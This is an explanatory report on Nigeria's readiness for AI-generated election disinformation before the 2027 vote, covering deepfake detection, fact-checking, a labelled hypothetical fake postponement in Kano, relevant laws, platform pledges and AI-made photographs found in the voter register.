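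Watermarked audio can be distorted as it circulates online, like any other file. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) treats withstanding such distortion as a basic requirement for both watermarks and ordinary detectors, and tests them with background noise and Opus compression down to 1 kilobit per second. An election commission would want similar test results for voice notes before relying on a company's watermark.

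### Checks that people can make

People cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one by listening. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game in English, deciding whether each clip they heard was real or fake. Players correctly identified 71 percent of the fakes, about the same as in a similar study in 2021. But they recognised only 64 percent of the genuine clips, down from 73 percent, and called the rest fake.

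The players had chosen to take part and knew that about half the clips were fake, so people hearing a voice note from a relative may be much less suspicious. Even so, the fall in trust should concern INEC, because a campaign that only teaches Nigerians to look out for cloned voices could make them reject more genuine ones. A detector in the same study was 94.5 percent accurate, but the clips came mostly from published collections, not from messaging apps.

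The most convincing check is to find the original. A reverse image search takes a still from a video and looks for earlier copies, which may have different words or a different date. TheCable describes a video in which Peter Obi seemed to talk about Burkina Faso's leadership. No news outlet had reported the remarks and no aide had confirmed them. Dubawa traced the footage to a media address in which Obi had spoken only about governance in Nigeria. Anyone could compare the two without having to trust software.

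If the whole recording is synthetic, there is no original to find, so fact-checkers have to compare the voice with earlier speeches. Chioma Iruke of the Centre for Democracy and Development says in Dubawa's *The growing threat of audio deepfakes* that studying how someone speaks can take a week and sometimes months. She was recalling the "Yes Daddy" audio, a supposed phone call between Obi and the preacher David Oyedepo. Elizabeth Ogunbamowo, a fact-checker at Dubawa, says she had to drop some audio claims during the 2023 presidential election because she couldn't be sure of them.

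When Dubawa checked suspicious recordings related to Ghana's December 2024 election, it also got inconsistent results from several detectors and went back to comparing the politicians' speech patterns with previous interviews. Kunle Adebajo, the head of investigations at HumAngle, recommends first giving a detector one file known to be genuine and another known to be AI-made. Dubawa did the first half of this in May 2026, when it ran two real Tinubu speeches through Hiya alongside the voice notes. Adebajo also warns that breathing and background noise are no longer reliable signs of a real recording, which slightly weakens the part of Dubawa's Tinubu analysis that relied on missing breaths.

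A checker can try to confirm when and where a video was filmed by comparing buildings, road signs, weather and shadows with maps, photographs and records. Election footage has extra clues, such as the name of the returning officer, the polling unit's code and the parties on the ballot. A mismatch can quickly disprove a caption, but a match is weaker evidence because someone could have changed only the words in a genuine video from the right place.

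Checkers can also ask the person shown or heard. If a voice note seems to have the resident electoral commissioner ordering election staff in Kano to stop work, the obvious first step is to call the commissioner, which might take five minutes. But the commissioner would have a reason to deny a real order as well as a fake one. A denial is much stronger with evidence others can check, such as a full recording of the same meeting or staff who received different instructions.

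*Deepfake-Eval-2024* used a rule for labelling audio that INEC could adopt. When analysts couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs that it was fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They never relied on detectors alone, and they labelled material they couldn't settle "unknown". On election night, an "unknown" from INEC might frustrate people, but it would do less damage than a verdict the commission had to withdraw the next day.

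### Why deepfake detection misses recycled footage

A deepfake detector examines only the recording, so it can't detect a false caption on old footage. If someone presents video of the 2022 declaration of Osun's governor as the 2026 declaration, the detector should correctly report that the video is genuine.

The person spreading the lie could even post this answer as proof that the video is authentic. INEC and fact-checkers should therefore avoid calling a clip "real" when they mean only that they found no sign of AI. The distinction would have come up repeatedly in Osun, where misused genuine images were much more common than AI fakes.

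Software can also calculate a fingerprint of a video or image that changes little when someone compresses or resizes it, then compare it with a library of older material. If INEC's platform kept fingerprints of videos from past elections and of every clip that fact-checkers had debunked, it could recognise many of them when someone reposted them. It would miss footage that was not in the library, such as a clip from a foreign election that nobody had collected. People would still have to read the caption, since a news programme may show old footage and label it correctly.

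### How to find coordinated accounts

Investigators looking for a coordinated campaign usually start by collecting posts and recording who shared what and when. They link two accounts each time both post the same text, picture or web address within a short period. Accounts that are repeatedly linked form a cluster, which a person can examine for other similarities, such as creation dates, profile pictures or sudden changes of subject.

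Two accounts sharing the same clip within a minute of each other is very weak evidence of coordination. Suppose 10,000 accounts each share a clip once during a day, at random times. Any given pair has about a 1 in 720 chance of matching this closely, but there are about 50 million pairs, so roughly 69,000 would match by chance. If the same accounts each shared three different clips at random times, probably no pair would match on all three. Repeated matches are therefore much better evidence of coordination than one dramatic burst of posts.

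When a state's result comes in, thousands of real supporters may share it within the same minute without any plan, so investigators need to compare suspicious accounts with ordinary ones that followed the same event. They should give more weight to odd details that independent users' posts would be unlikely to have in common, such as the same spelling mistake in an invented vote total for Kano.

Even a clear pattern may not show deception. Party volunteers who use their own names can agree on a hashtag and a time to post it, which is normal campaigning. Adebajo advises treating a recording as suspicious if a closed circle of accounts with a history of spreading propaganda is sharing it. That is a reason to investigate, but such accounts can also share genuine recordings.

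Social media companies can see which accounts share devices, phone numbers and internet connections, information that outside investigators lack. They can use it to tell whether three hundred accounts belong to three hundred voters or are run by one office. INEC's AI Division could find a pattern of coordination on X by itself, but it would probably need the company's records to prove who was behind it.

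## Who can correct, remove or punish an election fake in Nigeria?

INEC can publicly deny a fake, but it can't order a website to take one down or fine the person who made it. Social media companies decide whether to remove public copies, the police look for the author, and only a court can convict anyone. Nigeria does not appear to have passed a law specifically on deepfakes, although several existing offences cover them. The main weakness is that most of the legal powers take days or months to use.

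### A hypothetical postponement

Suppose a voice note in Hausa starts to spread through WhatsApp groups in Kano State early on 16 January. The speaker sounds like INEC's resident electoral commissioner for Kano and says that voting there has moved to the following Saturday. This case and the times below are invented. The times assume that polls are open from 8:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., as in 2023.

| Time | What happens | What costs time |
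|---|---|---|
| 6:30 a.m. | The voice note starts to spread | INEC's planned monitoring platform would follow public posts, not private groups |
| 7:10 a.m. | A voter sends it to fact-checkers, and a polling official phones INEC's state office | People who believe the message have no reason to report it |
| 7:20 a.m. | Fact-checkers call the commissioner | She is sending out ballot papers and doesn't answer |
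| 8:00 a.m. | She tells them the message is fake | Her staff wait for headquarters in Abuja to approve a statement |
| 8:40 a.m. | INEC and the fact-checkers publish corrections | The polls have already opened |
| 9:15 a.m. | A radio presenter plays the voice note on air | Nobody at the station has seen the correction |
| 10:00 a.m. | INEC asks social media companies to remove public copies | Each company applies its own rules, and a reviewer has to understand Hausa |
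| Afternoon | Police start looking for the author | The polls are about to close |

A fake message announcing a voting delay in Kano would be plausible. Nigeria's National Assembly replaced the country's election law in February 2026. Section 24 of the new law, the *Electoral Act, 2026*, lets INEC postpone voting in only the affected area if it has a "cogent and verifiable" reason, so a delay in Kano alone could be lawful. INEC can also delegate its powers to a resident electoral commissioner, so a listener could not dismiss the message just because a state official seemed to be speaking.

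INEC can easily check the message because it knows whether it has postponed the vote. Even so, more than two hours pass in this example before anyone publishes a correction. INEC would also have to check whether any polling units in Kano really were delayed, because a blanket denial would look bad if ballot papers had failed to reach two wards.

INEC could save much of that time by preparing now. It could tell voters that it will post any postponement on its website and never announce one by voice note alone. It could also give fact-checkers a second phone number in every state that someone will answer. TechCabal reports that Nigerian fact-checkers are turning to prebunking, which means giving people facts before a falsehood spreads, because they struggle to respond in time. One interviewee told TechCabal that Nigerians were particularly vulnerable to fake audio because they tend to trust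 voice recordings.

### The fact-checkers

Dubawa and CDD Fact Check look for political claims online and publish verdicts with the supporting evidence. During elections, Dubawa and its partners in the Nigerian Fact-Checkers' Coalition divide the work.

On the day of the Osun governorship election in August, the coalition checked claims mostly by asking officials, searching for earlier reports and consulting its own observer in the state. An X user claimed that APC thugs had carried off election materials in Boripe, a local government area. According to Dubawa, the coalition contacted INEC's commissioner for Osun, Oluwatoyin Babalola, and the police commissioner in charge of election security, Samuel Etaifo. Both said they had received no such report, and the coalition rated the claim incorrect.

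The evidence was too weak for that verdict. News of a theft can take hours to reach the state capital, and both officials had an interest in the day appearing to go well. "No confirmation yet" would have been safer. The same method would work much better for the fake postponement, because the commissioner is the supposed speaker and INEC would have made the decision.

The coalition was more careful about a video of 33 "imported voters" under arrest at a hotel in Ede. A police spokesman confirmed that officers had arrested 33 people there but could not say whether the video was genuine. A reverse image search found a newspaper report with a similar picture, and the coalition rated the claim partly correct.

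In January the same organisations will have to cover 36 states and the Federal Capital Territory on one day. Dapo Olorunyomi, CJID's chief executive, said in September that falsehoods often spread faster than journalists and fact-checkers can respond (allAfrica). The Centre for Democracy and Development also warned about misinformation at a regional conference in Awka in March (Nmeregini, 2026, *Information Integrity Key To Credible Nigeria’s 2027 Elections*).

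The fact-checkers' links with INEC seem to consist mainly of phone calls, shared events and joint voter education. The information coalition that INEC proposed in October could turn these into a standing arrangement with agreed contacts. That would save time on election day, but fact-checkers could lose credibility if they seemed to speak for a commission that most Nigerians do not trust. They also have to be free to report that INEC is wrong. The head of the police, Olatunji Disu, has publicly praised CJID and Dubawa for exposing AI-generated disinformation, according to allAfrica, and this may make some opposition supporters wary of them.

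### Radio and private messages

In the Kano example, a correction on X would not reach many of the people who heard the voice note. *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation* (Ohamadike, 2026) cites an Afrobarometer survey of 38 countries in which 59 percent of people got news from radio at least a few times a week, and 50 percent from social media. Radio was the main source for rural residents, people living in poverty and those with no formal education.

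Community radio producers often receive clips from listeners through WhatsApp and sometimes broadcast them unchecked during call-in programmes, according to Ohamadike. A fake voice note can therefore reach a whole district by fooling one producer. People can also play it aloud in a minibus. The other passengers don't have the file on their phones, so they would not see a warning posted beneath it later.

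Larger broadcasters make the same mistake. In November 2022, Arise TV cited a forged INEC statement in reporting that the commission was investigating Tinubu, then a candidate, over an old drug case in the United States. INEC disowned the statement, Arise apologised, and the National Broadcasting Commission (NBC), which regulates radio and television, fined the station 2 million naira. But in May 2023 a Federal High Court judge barred the NBC from fining broadcasters, ruling that only a court could do so. The NBC can still warn stations before the vote, which would be more useful in the Kano case than a fine weeks afterwards.

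WhatsApp can't search private messages for the voice note because it encrypts them so that only the sender and recipients can read or hear them. It does slow the spread of messages by letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time once it has passed through a chain of five or more forwards. A group's administrator can delete the voice note for every member, so the quickest way to remove it from private groups may be to persuade hundreds of administrators to delete it.

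A correction could follow the same route. INEC's Kano office could send a short message in Hausa to radio stations, party agents, religious leaders and group administrators. The message should point people to INEC's website or tell them that officials are at their polling unit, rather than simply ask them to trust another recording. The telecommunications operators in INEC's proposed coalition could text their subscribers in Kano, but INEC would need to agree the wording and procedure with them before election day.

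### Offences under the Electoral Act

The sections of the Electoral Act on INEC's functions, campaigning and offences do not mention AI, deepfakes or the removal of online content. But most of the offences concern what a person did, whatever tool they used, so they can apply to AI fakes.

| Section | Offence | Penalty on conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 119(1) | Forging a result form | Up to two years in prison |
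| 124(4) | Publishing a result that the person knows is false, or that differs from the signed certificate | Four years in prison |
| 127(b) | Publishing a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, knowingly or recklessly | Up to 200,000 naira, six months in prison, or both |
| 127(c) | Publishing a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct to affect the election, without reasonable grounds to believe it | Up to 200,000 naira, six months in prison, or both |
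| 132(c) | Using a "fraudulent device or contrivance" to stop someone from voting freely | 2 million naira or three years in prison |

The fines under section 127 are tiny compared with campaign budgets. The Act lets a presidential candidate spend up to 10 billion naira, which is 50,000 times the maximum fine for a deepfake that slanders an opponent. Prison is a more serious deterrent for someone who expects INEC to prosecute.

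Section 118 of the Act makes it an offence to publish a statement you know is false to prevent people from registering to vote. The part of the Act on offences has no equivalent for false statements about when or where to vote, such as the fake postponement. A prosecutor would probably have to use section 132 and persuade a court that a cloned voice is a fraudulent device. That reading seems reasonable, but prosecution would be simpler if lawmakers had extended the registration offence to voting.

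The rule on false results, by contrast, may cover too much. Read literally, section 124(4) could apply to someone who honestly publishes a tally from party agents' copies of the result sheets, if INEC's signed certificate later shows different figures. The certificate itself might be wrong. A court could read the section more narrowly, but the threat of four years in prison might still deter people from publishing genuine evidence of a discrepancy.

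Section 100 also bans material that promotes or opposes a party or candidate from "any print or electronic media" on polling day and in the 24 hours before it. An individual who publishes such material faces a fine of 3 million to 5 million naira, up to six months in prison, or both. A deepfake of Obi endorsing Tinubu, published on the morning of the vote, would probably break this ban, since the wording seems broad enough to include social media. The fake postponement would not, unless it also promoted or opposed a party or candidate.

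### INEC's power to punish

INEC's lawyers prosecute offences under the Electoral Act, but a magistrate's court or high court decides guilt and sentence. The commission can't itself impose the fines in the table. The Act's provisions on the commission's functions also don't give it power to order a company or an individual to remove a post.

INEC could make rules about AI in campaigns, such as requiring parties to label AI-made adverts, because section 99 requires candidates and parties to campaign under regulations INEC sets. However, the section's penalties apply only to breaches of its rules on equal media time, so a party that ignored a labelling rule would not commit an offence under section 99.

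INEC's prosecution record also suggests that a forger is unlikely to be punished. Nigeria has well over 100,000 polling units, but Mahmood Yakubu, then INEC's chairman, said in 2022 that the commission had filed 125 cases of electoral offences since the 2015 elections and won 60 convictions. INEC depends on the police to investigate and make arrests, so it can't prosecute anonymous forgers until the police identify them.

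Even a conviction would not give Kano's voters another chance to vote. Only a candidate or party that took part in the election can challenge the result, and a court can uphold it if the election substantially followed the Act's principles and any breach did not substantially affect the outcome. A losing candidate would struggle to prove how many people stayed home because of a voice note.

### The Cybercrimes Act and the police

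The police are more likely to rely on the Cybercrimes Act of 2015, which lawmakers amended in February 2024. Section 24 now makes it an offence to send a message by computer that the sender knows is false, in order to cause a breakdown of law and order or pose a threat to life. The penalty is a fine of up to 7 million naira, up to three years in prison, or both. The original version was much broader and also covered false messages sent to cause annoyance, insult or "needless anxiety".

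The amended offence fits an audio clip designed to start a riot better than it fits the postponement, since someone who tells voters to stay at home is not obviously trying to cause disorder. Section 22 is a better match because it prohibits fraudulently impersonating someone to gain an advantage or cause a disadvantage, whether or not the impersonator uses AI. The penalty is up to five years in prison. Section 13 covers creating inauthentic computer data that people are meant to treat as genuine, so it could apply to an edited photograph of a result sheet as well as to a cloned voice.

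Development Diaries' *Nigeria Wants to Fight AI Deepfakes Before 2027* argues that Nigerian law remains largely unprepared for AI-generated disinformation. The criticism is fair for the rules on removing fakes, but less fair for the criminal law, which already gives prosecutors several offences to use. Identifying who made a fake is much harder than finding an offence to charge.

Finding out who made a fake falls mainly to the police's National Cybercrime Centre. In the Kano case, officers would have to trace the voice note back by asking each person who had forwarded it to them. They could then ask a telecommunications company who had registered a number, but that person might have forwarded the clip in good faith. If the author used a SIM card registered to someone else, the investigation could end there. The presidency announced an arrest over the fake Tinubu voice notes about a week after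 they appeared. If an investigation in January took as long, it would finish well after the presidential result.

Other agencies share the work. Media Rights Agenda's *Lagos Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (2026) covers election preparations by INEC, the police cybercrime centre, the justice ministry, the human rights commission and the regulators of broadcasting, information technology and advertising. The June meeting also included scenario exercises and a discussion of how the institutions should coordinate. This is useful practice because a fake announcement that the election had been postponed could involve at least four of the seven within hours.

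### The code of practice for online platforms

Nigeria's closest thing to a removal procedure is a 2022 code of practice issued by the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the IT regulator. When a user or an authorised government agency reports unlawful content, a platform must acknowledge the complaint and take the content down within 48 hours. That limit is eight times as long as the polls would be open in the Kano example, so a platform could comply fully and still leave the voice note up until the next day.

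The code names NITDA, the communications regulator and the broadcasting regulator as authorised agencies, along with any other agency empowered by its own law. The Electoral Act does not clearly give INEC that authority. INEC could still report the clip as any user can, or ask NITDA to report it, though that would involve another office.

Large platforms also have to file annual compliance reports. At the October AI forum, Google's head of government affairs for West Africa, Adewolu Adene, said NITDA had recognised the company for its reporting, according to The Sun. NITDA reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and TikTok removed about 58.9 million pieces of content and closed about 13.6 million accounts in 2024. The totals don't show how much of this moderation concerned politics or how quickly the companies acted, so they are weak evidence of how a platform would respond to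 an urgent request from INEC.

### Bills that have not become law

No bill specifically on deepfakes appears to have passed by early December 2026. Rules on AI are most likely to come from a bill on electronic transactions and digital government. The National Assembly's text of the bill lists a framework for developing and using AI responsibly among its objectives. THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), published on 9 July, probably refers to this bill, but the Senate adjourned later that month until September, and there is no sign that the bill has since become law.

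Ogundapo (2026) reports in *NASS Roundup* that senators were also considering whether to make social media companies open offices in Nigeria. A local office might give INEC someone to call on election morning, but the government could also threaten the office's staff with arrest.

An older National Assembly bill went much further. It aimed to prevent the transmission of false statements, cut off funding for sites that repeatedly carried them, and control bots and coordinated accounts. Senators debated it in 2019, when critics called it the social media bill, but never passed it. It would have let the police order people to stop transmitting a statement. This would have been fast, but it would have left the police to decide what was true.

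African Liberty's *Safeguarding Nigeria's Elections in the AI Era* (2026) suggests a lighter approach. It recommends complementing Nigeria's Electoral Act with measures similar to a South African proposal, which would require labels on AI-generated political content and penalise deliberate use of manipulated media. Labels could help with adverts from registered parties, but someone who had cloned a commissioner's voice to keep people from voting would be unlikely to label the recording as synthetic.

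### What the technology companies have promised

Several companies have promised to help, mostly in general terms. Suleiman (2026) reports in *Meta, Google, Microsoft to support INEC in tackling false claims* that the three companies made their pledges at different forums in October. TikTok announced its election measures on 16 November.

| Company | Promise for 2027 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
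| Microsoft | Restrict AI images of candidates, accept reports of misleading content and send someone to a local election situation room if invited | It does not run the networks where most election clips spread |
| Google | Help INEC against false claims and improve its recognition of harmful content in Nigerian languages | Its own official says the work is unfinished |
| TikTok | Run an Election Centre with INEC and a Nigerian elections taskforce, and act on misleading AI content and false voting information | It does not appear to have set a public deadline for removals |
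| Meta, including WhatsApp | Help INEC against false claims | Meta cannot read private WhatsApp messages, and WhatsApp does not appear to have made a separate pledge |
| X | No specific pledge appears to be public | INEC would have to rely on X's ordinary rules and reporting tools |

TikTok's promise is the most relevant to the fake postponement because it expressly covers false information about voting procedures. Dubawa will supply videos for the Election Centre on how to spot manipulated content, allAfrica reports. This is largely the same approach as for the previous election, when TikTok (2023) also promised warning banners on videos that reviewers could not verify and an election hub with INEC.

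At the October forum, participants asked the companies how they would catch threats in local languages, or in live broadcasts where a speaker starts harmlessly and then makes false claims. Adene said it would be "deceitful" to claim that Google had perfected its system, and cited a shortage of training data in Nigerian languages. In the Kano case, a reviewer who didn't understand Hausa might not realise that the voice note was about an election.

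Microsoft's Dave Leichtman told the forum that the company was "100 per cent willing" to send a representative to a situation room, and that he had done the same job in the United States and Canada. This promise of direct contact might be the most useful of all if Meta, TikTok and X made it too. Microsoft also said it still honours a 2024 agreement among technology companies to combat deceptive AI in elections, although it formally expired at the end of that year.

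INEC and the companies have also launched an AI competition. The final is in Lagos on 16 December, and selected projects will receive technical support afterwards (Suleiman, 2026, *INEC, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Rise Networks launch AI hackathon*). That leaves one month before the presidential vote, which is very little time to test a new tool and train people to use it.

Nigeria can penalise technology companies. Its consumer protection regulator fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of users' data and other practices, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. But the investigation took more than three years and was not about election content.

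### The free-speech objection

Critics worry that officials will use laws against false information to silence journalists and opponents, and past cases under the Cybercrimes Act support that worry. In May 2024, after lawmakers had narrowed section 24 of the Act, police held Daniel Ojukwu, a reporter for the Foundation for Investigative Journalism, for more than a week over an article alleging corruption. Later that year, prosecutors charged four online journalists under the Act over reports about the head of a large bank. They also charged the lawyer Dele Farotimi over his claims of corruption in the courts, then dropped the case after the senior lawyer he had accused withdrew his complaint.

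The case closest to an election dispute began in 2025, when Omoyele Sowore, an activist and former presidential candidate, called President Tinubu a criminal on social media. The State Security Service, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, demanded that X take down the post, then charged Sowore under the Cybercrimes Act, alleging that he knowingly made a false statement to cause disorder. Sowore denied the charges. Many people would see his post as a political insult rather than a factual claim like a forged election notice.

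In his September lecture, Olorunyomi named the Act's use against the press as one of several pressures on journalism. In July, the campaign group SERAP threatened to sue the National Assembly over a proposal to let the data protection commission regulate social media (Soyele, 2026, *SERAP Vows To Sue NASS Over Bill*). The government had earlier blocked Twitter, now X, for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari.

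The authorities reply that false messages can do serious harm and that free expression has legal limits. Disu said in November that someone could attack an election with false information, without firearms. Nigeria's Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument in 2019, when it upheld the original section 24 as constitutional. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, disagreed in 2022 and told Nigeria to change the section, and lawmakers narrowed it two years later. The government can fairly cite this change in response to its critics, but the arrests and charges since then suggest that the new wording alone has not stopped officials from using the law against reporting and insults.

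The objection is much weaker against a correction than against an arrest. If INEC posts that voting in Kano is going ahead, it silences nobody, and anyone who doubts the post can check at a polling unit. Prosecution is more likely to punish the wrong person, as Onanuga's mistaken call in May to prosecute Martins Otse showed.

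## How did AI-generated photographs get into the voters' register?

According to INEC, some of its own registration officers put the AI-generated photographs in the register. In late October 2026, people checking the draft list of voters for the 2027 elections found photographs that seemed to be AI-made. INEC has since reported 54 officials in ten states to law enforcement and removed about 1.6 million invalid registrations from its latest registration drive. Most of those registrations probably did not involve AI, and INEC does not appear to have published a count of the AI-made photographs.

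### From the paper display to the screenshots

INEC registered new voters from August 2025 to July 2026. Before certifying a register, it publishes a draft, called the preliminary register, so that people can report mistakes and object to entries. It displayed paper copies of this draft in wards across the country from 9 to 15 October.

INEC put the same list online on 26 October, after the legal deadline, according to Suleiman (2026), in *INEC publishes preliminary voter register online after missing legal deadline*. The period for objections had ended 11 days earlier. Neighbours can check a paper list because they may know that a man on it died last year or that nobody of that name lives on the street. The online list also let someone in Lagos look at photographs from Edo State, where several of the suspicious ones were. Users shared screenshots of entries that Salaudeen (2026), in *Voters’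 register scandal*, places mainly in Etsako West and Esan Central, two of Edo's local government areas.

INEC opened an investigation the next day. In a statement quoted by Ugwu (2026) in *INEC launches investigation into voter register AI-generated photographs*, National Commissioner Mohammed Haruna said that officials had already flagged some questionable records during the paper display, and that the online copy did not reflect the corrections INEC was making. He mentioned "possible technical or procedural lapses" but did not yet blame INEC's staff.

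### How the records got in

Lawrence Bayode, who heads INEC's ICT Department, said on Arise Television on 30 October that some registration officers had used the login details that let them add voters to add irregular records. Some of the photographs were AI-generated, while others were the result of "very bad registration", according to Agbo (2026), in *INEC ICT director reveals how AI-generated photos entered voter register*. Bayode said INEC knew what the officers had done and how, but not why.

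Two days later, Bayode said on Channels Television that some people had used official credentials to exploit a procedure called special registration and create questionable voter profiles. INEC normally takes a new voter's fingerprints and photograph, but people with missing fingers may be unable to give a full set of prints, so officers can register them under different rules.

The provision is necessary because some disabled people could not register without it. The journalist Ezekiel Obi (2026) reports in *INEC says it's fully ready to deliver credible #NigeriaDecides2027* that INEC's audited register includes 232,658 people with disabilities of ten kinds. Only some of them would need special registration. Requiring a second official to approve each case would make abuse harder without excluding those who need the provision.

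The officers may have invented people to help a candidate, or to make it look as if they had registered more voters than they had. The records would look similar either way, and nobody has shown which explanation is right.

### What ABIS compares

INEC looks for duplicate registrations with its Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS). Software of this kind converts each fingerprint and face into numbers, then scores how similar one person's numbers are to another's. If two records are similar enough, ABIS flags them as a possible duplicate. It searches only INEC's own records. An authorised official makes the final decision to remove someone.

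People have to review the flags because the software makes so many comparisons. Checking 11 million new registrations against the 93 million existing ones involves about a quadrillion pairs. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, it would produce about a million false matches. Comparing fingerprints as well as faces should reduce that number considerably.

A duplicate check shows whether someone appears in the register more than once, but not whether that person exists. A newly generated face belongs to nobody, so it may match no other photograph and pass. In an ordinary registration, fingerprints provide a second check, because a person who gives the same prints for two records should be caught even if the faces look different. Special registration weakens this check because there may be few or no prints to compare.

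INEC needs other evidence to find an invented person, such as a test during registration that a living person is in front of the camera. Unusual patterns in an officer's work might also help. Bayode credited ABIS with finding the irregular records but did not explain how it identified them. Perhaps officers had reused the same faces or fingerprints. ABIS was probably not the only source of evidence, because INEC's technical assessment also looked at substituted photographs, unusual registration patterns and irregularities in individual transactions, according to allAfrica.

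### Was the number 268 or 268,000?

In the Channels interview, Bayode seemed to say that ABIS had flagged only 268 suspicious records. *INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (Innocent, 2026) quotes him as saying INEC was examining "all these 268 records". That would be about one in 384,000 entries on a register of 103 million.

He almost certainly meant 268,000. A day later, *INEC investigates officials over fake voter registrations* (Bakare, 2026) reported him as saying that ABIS had flagged about 1.5 million new registrations. THISDAY's *INEC Removes 1.6m Invalid Registrations From Voters Register* (2026) reported the exact figures Amupitan gave on 9 November. ABIS had flagged 1,545,052 records, and INEC had confirmed that 1,277,052 of them were invalid and left them out of the draft. The other 268,000 had been flagged but not confirmed as invalid.

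| New registrations, August 2025 to July 2026 | Records |
|---|---|
| Total collected | 11,088,238 |
| Flagged by ABIS | 1,545,052 |
| Confirmed invalid before the display | 1,277,052 |
| Reviewed after the display | 268,000 |
| Removed after that review | 217,722 |
| Kept after that review | 50,278 |
| Found invalid in additional screening and removed | 113,886 |
| Total removed as invalid | 1,608,660 |

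The 268,000 records made up about 0.26 percent of the whole register and 2.4 percent of the new registrations. The total number of new registrations is a little uncertain. *Nigeria's Registered Voters Rise to 103 Million* (Suleiman, 2026) reports that INEC had given it as 10,772,421 in early October. That differs from the total used here by about 316,000, which is more than the number of records under review, and INEC does not appear to have explained the difference.

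Salaudeen asked why INEC had not removed suspicious entries before publishing the draft. It appears from the figures that ABIS had flagged the 268,000 records but officials had not yet decided what to do with them. INEC had a good reason not to delete them all at once, since 50,278, nearly one in five, turned out to be valid. But it could have announced beforehand that the draft contained records still under review. It does not appear to have done so, and many Nigerians learned of the problem from screenshots.

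### Why a flagged record may not be false

The 50,278 valid records show that ABIS flags some genuine voters, and it also misses some false entries. If the 268,000 were all that remained of the original flags, the 113,886 invalid records that INEC found later must have passed the first ABIS check, which would mean it caught about 93 percent of the new registrations INEC eventually removed. Its true success rate could be lower, because INEC may not have found every invalid record.

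None of these totals counts only AI-made photographs. A woman who moved from Kaduna to Abuja and registered again would be among the invalid records, even if both of her photographs were genuine. Salaudeen's article appeared under a line about "1.6m fake voters", but most of the 1.6 million were probably duplicates of this kind. To create them all, the 54 officials would have had to invent nearly 30,000 people each, on average.

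Many of the strange photographs that people shared online may not have been AI-made. Amupitan said most of them, along with most of the duplicates and unusual names, came from records INEC collected between 2011 and 2023. Realistic AI face generators became widely available only around 2019, so a record from before then could contain an AI-made face only if somebody had replaced the original photograph. That is possible, but for many of them a badly taken photograph is a simpler explanation. No independent examination of the photographs appears to be public.

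### Photographs that a phone has enhanced

INEC would remove only photographs that it had confirmed were entirely AI-generated. Other photographs can show signs of AI because many phones automatically smooth skin, sharpen a face or brighten a dark picture, and Bayode said INEC could not exclude people because of this.

This is the right distinction for a voters' register because each entry must belong to an eligible person. A 19-year-old whose phone removed a spot from her chin still has the right to vote. However, heavy editing could make it harder for the accreditation device to match her face on election day, so she might have to rely on her fingerprint.

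Deepfake detectors would be a poor way to apply the rule, because they can flag a genuine photograph that has been retouched, as may have happened with Obi's roundtable picture. INEC has not explained how it separates enhanced photographs from invented ones. The fairest method would be to ask voters to bring identification to an INEC office before INEC deletes their records, although that would take time and some genuine voters would not receive the message.

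### Duplicates, dead voters and missing names

Besides complaints about the photographs, Ukanwa (2026), in *INEC Probes Alleged AI Photos, Duplicate Voter Records In Register*, reported claims that several voter records shared one National Identification Number, which should belong to only one person. Some people also complained that the dead were still on the register, or that their own names were missing.

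INEC already knew about most of these problems. In February 2026, it listed duplicates, underage voters, non-citizens, dead voters and incomplete records as persistent faults in the register. It planned to have voters across the country confirm and update their details. But THISDAY reports that some groups worried the exercise was too close to the elections, and INEC postponed it until afterwards.

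The October complaints led INEC to clean up part of the older register anyway. On 9 November it approved the removal of duplicates and obvious errors from the 2011–2023 records. By 1 December it had found about 2.4 million invalid entries there, some for people who had registered two or three times, allAfrica reports. That is about seven times the number it removed from the new registrations after the display. Biometric software may have found many of these duplicates, but INEC seems to have dealt with them before the vote because of public pressure.

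The duplicates also slightly lowered the turnout figures. If all 2.4 million were on the 2023 register, removing them would raise that year's turnout from 26.7 percent to about 27.4 percent. Duplicate entries are therefore not the main reason Nigeria's recorded turnout is low.

INEC has made much less progress with dead voters. It removed 873 after verifying their deaths, which must be a tiny fraction of the true number on a register that dates from 2011. If only one in 200 registered voters died each year, that would be about 500,000 deaths. ABIS can't find dead voters because a death creates no second record to match, so INEC needs death records or reports from families.

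Amupitan said most of the voters whose names were missing had moved and registered again, when they should have asked INEC to transfer their existing registration. ABIS then cancelled the second registration, so their names remained at their old polling units. He advised them to check there. This explanation is plausible for many cases, but a voter who now lives several hundred kilometres away and finds out in January may have to travel or miss the election.

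### The officials under investigation

On 11 November, Haruna said that INEC had taken down the AI-generated photographs it had found and that staff in about ten states would face discipline. According to allAfrica, he said INEC would find it hard to stop the public from altering their photographs before uploading them, but could control its own staff.

On 1 December, Amupitan said the 54 officials were 19 permanent employees and 35 temporary workers, and that INEC had sent their names to law enforcement agencies, allAfrica reports. No charges appear to have followed by early December. INEC has not published the evidence against each person, so the claims against them remain allegations. It is also unclear how many of the 54 cases involve AI photographs rather than other irregularities.

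INEC had faced a similar problem in 2022, when it identified 23 staff who had carried out fake registrations, according to Daily Record's *INEC identifies 23 staff involved in fake voter registration*. That year it rejected 2,780,756 of 12,298,944 registrations, or 22.6 percent, compared with about 14.5 percent this time. The lower share is encouraging, but it may reflect fewer double registrations by voters and is weak evidence of less fraud by staff. More officials are under suspicion now, but this may be because INEC has become better at tracing them.

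Earlier in 2026, INEC also blamed a leak of a voter's details on officials who had misused their authorised access. TheNigeriaLawyer argued that such misuse raised concerns as serious as those raised by outside hacking. Defences against hackers do little to stop an officer who has a valid login, so INEC has to limit what each officer can do and check unusual activity quickly.

Amupitan has promised better biometric capture, authentication and verification during registration, which could help with the next register, but INEC finished registering voters for the 2027 elections in July. He also said on 1 December that INEC had adopted its AI governance framework. This is probably the AI policy that Haruna said INEC was still finalising on 11 November. Rules on how INEC uses AI would not necessarily stop an officer from registering an invented person.

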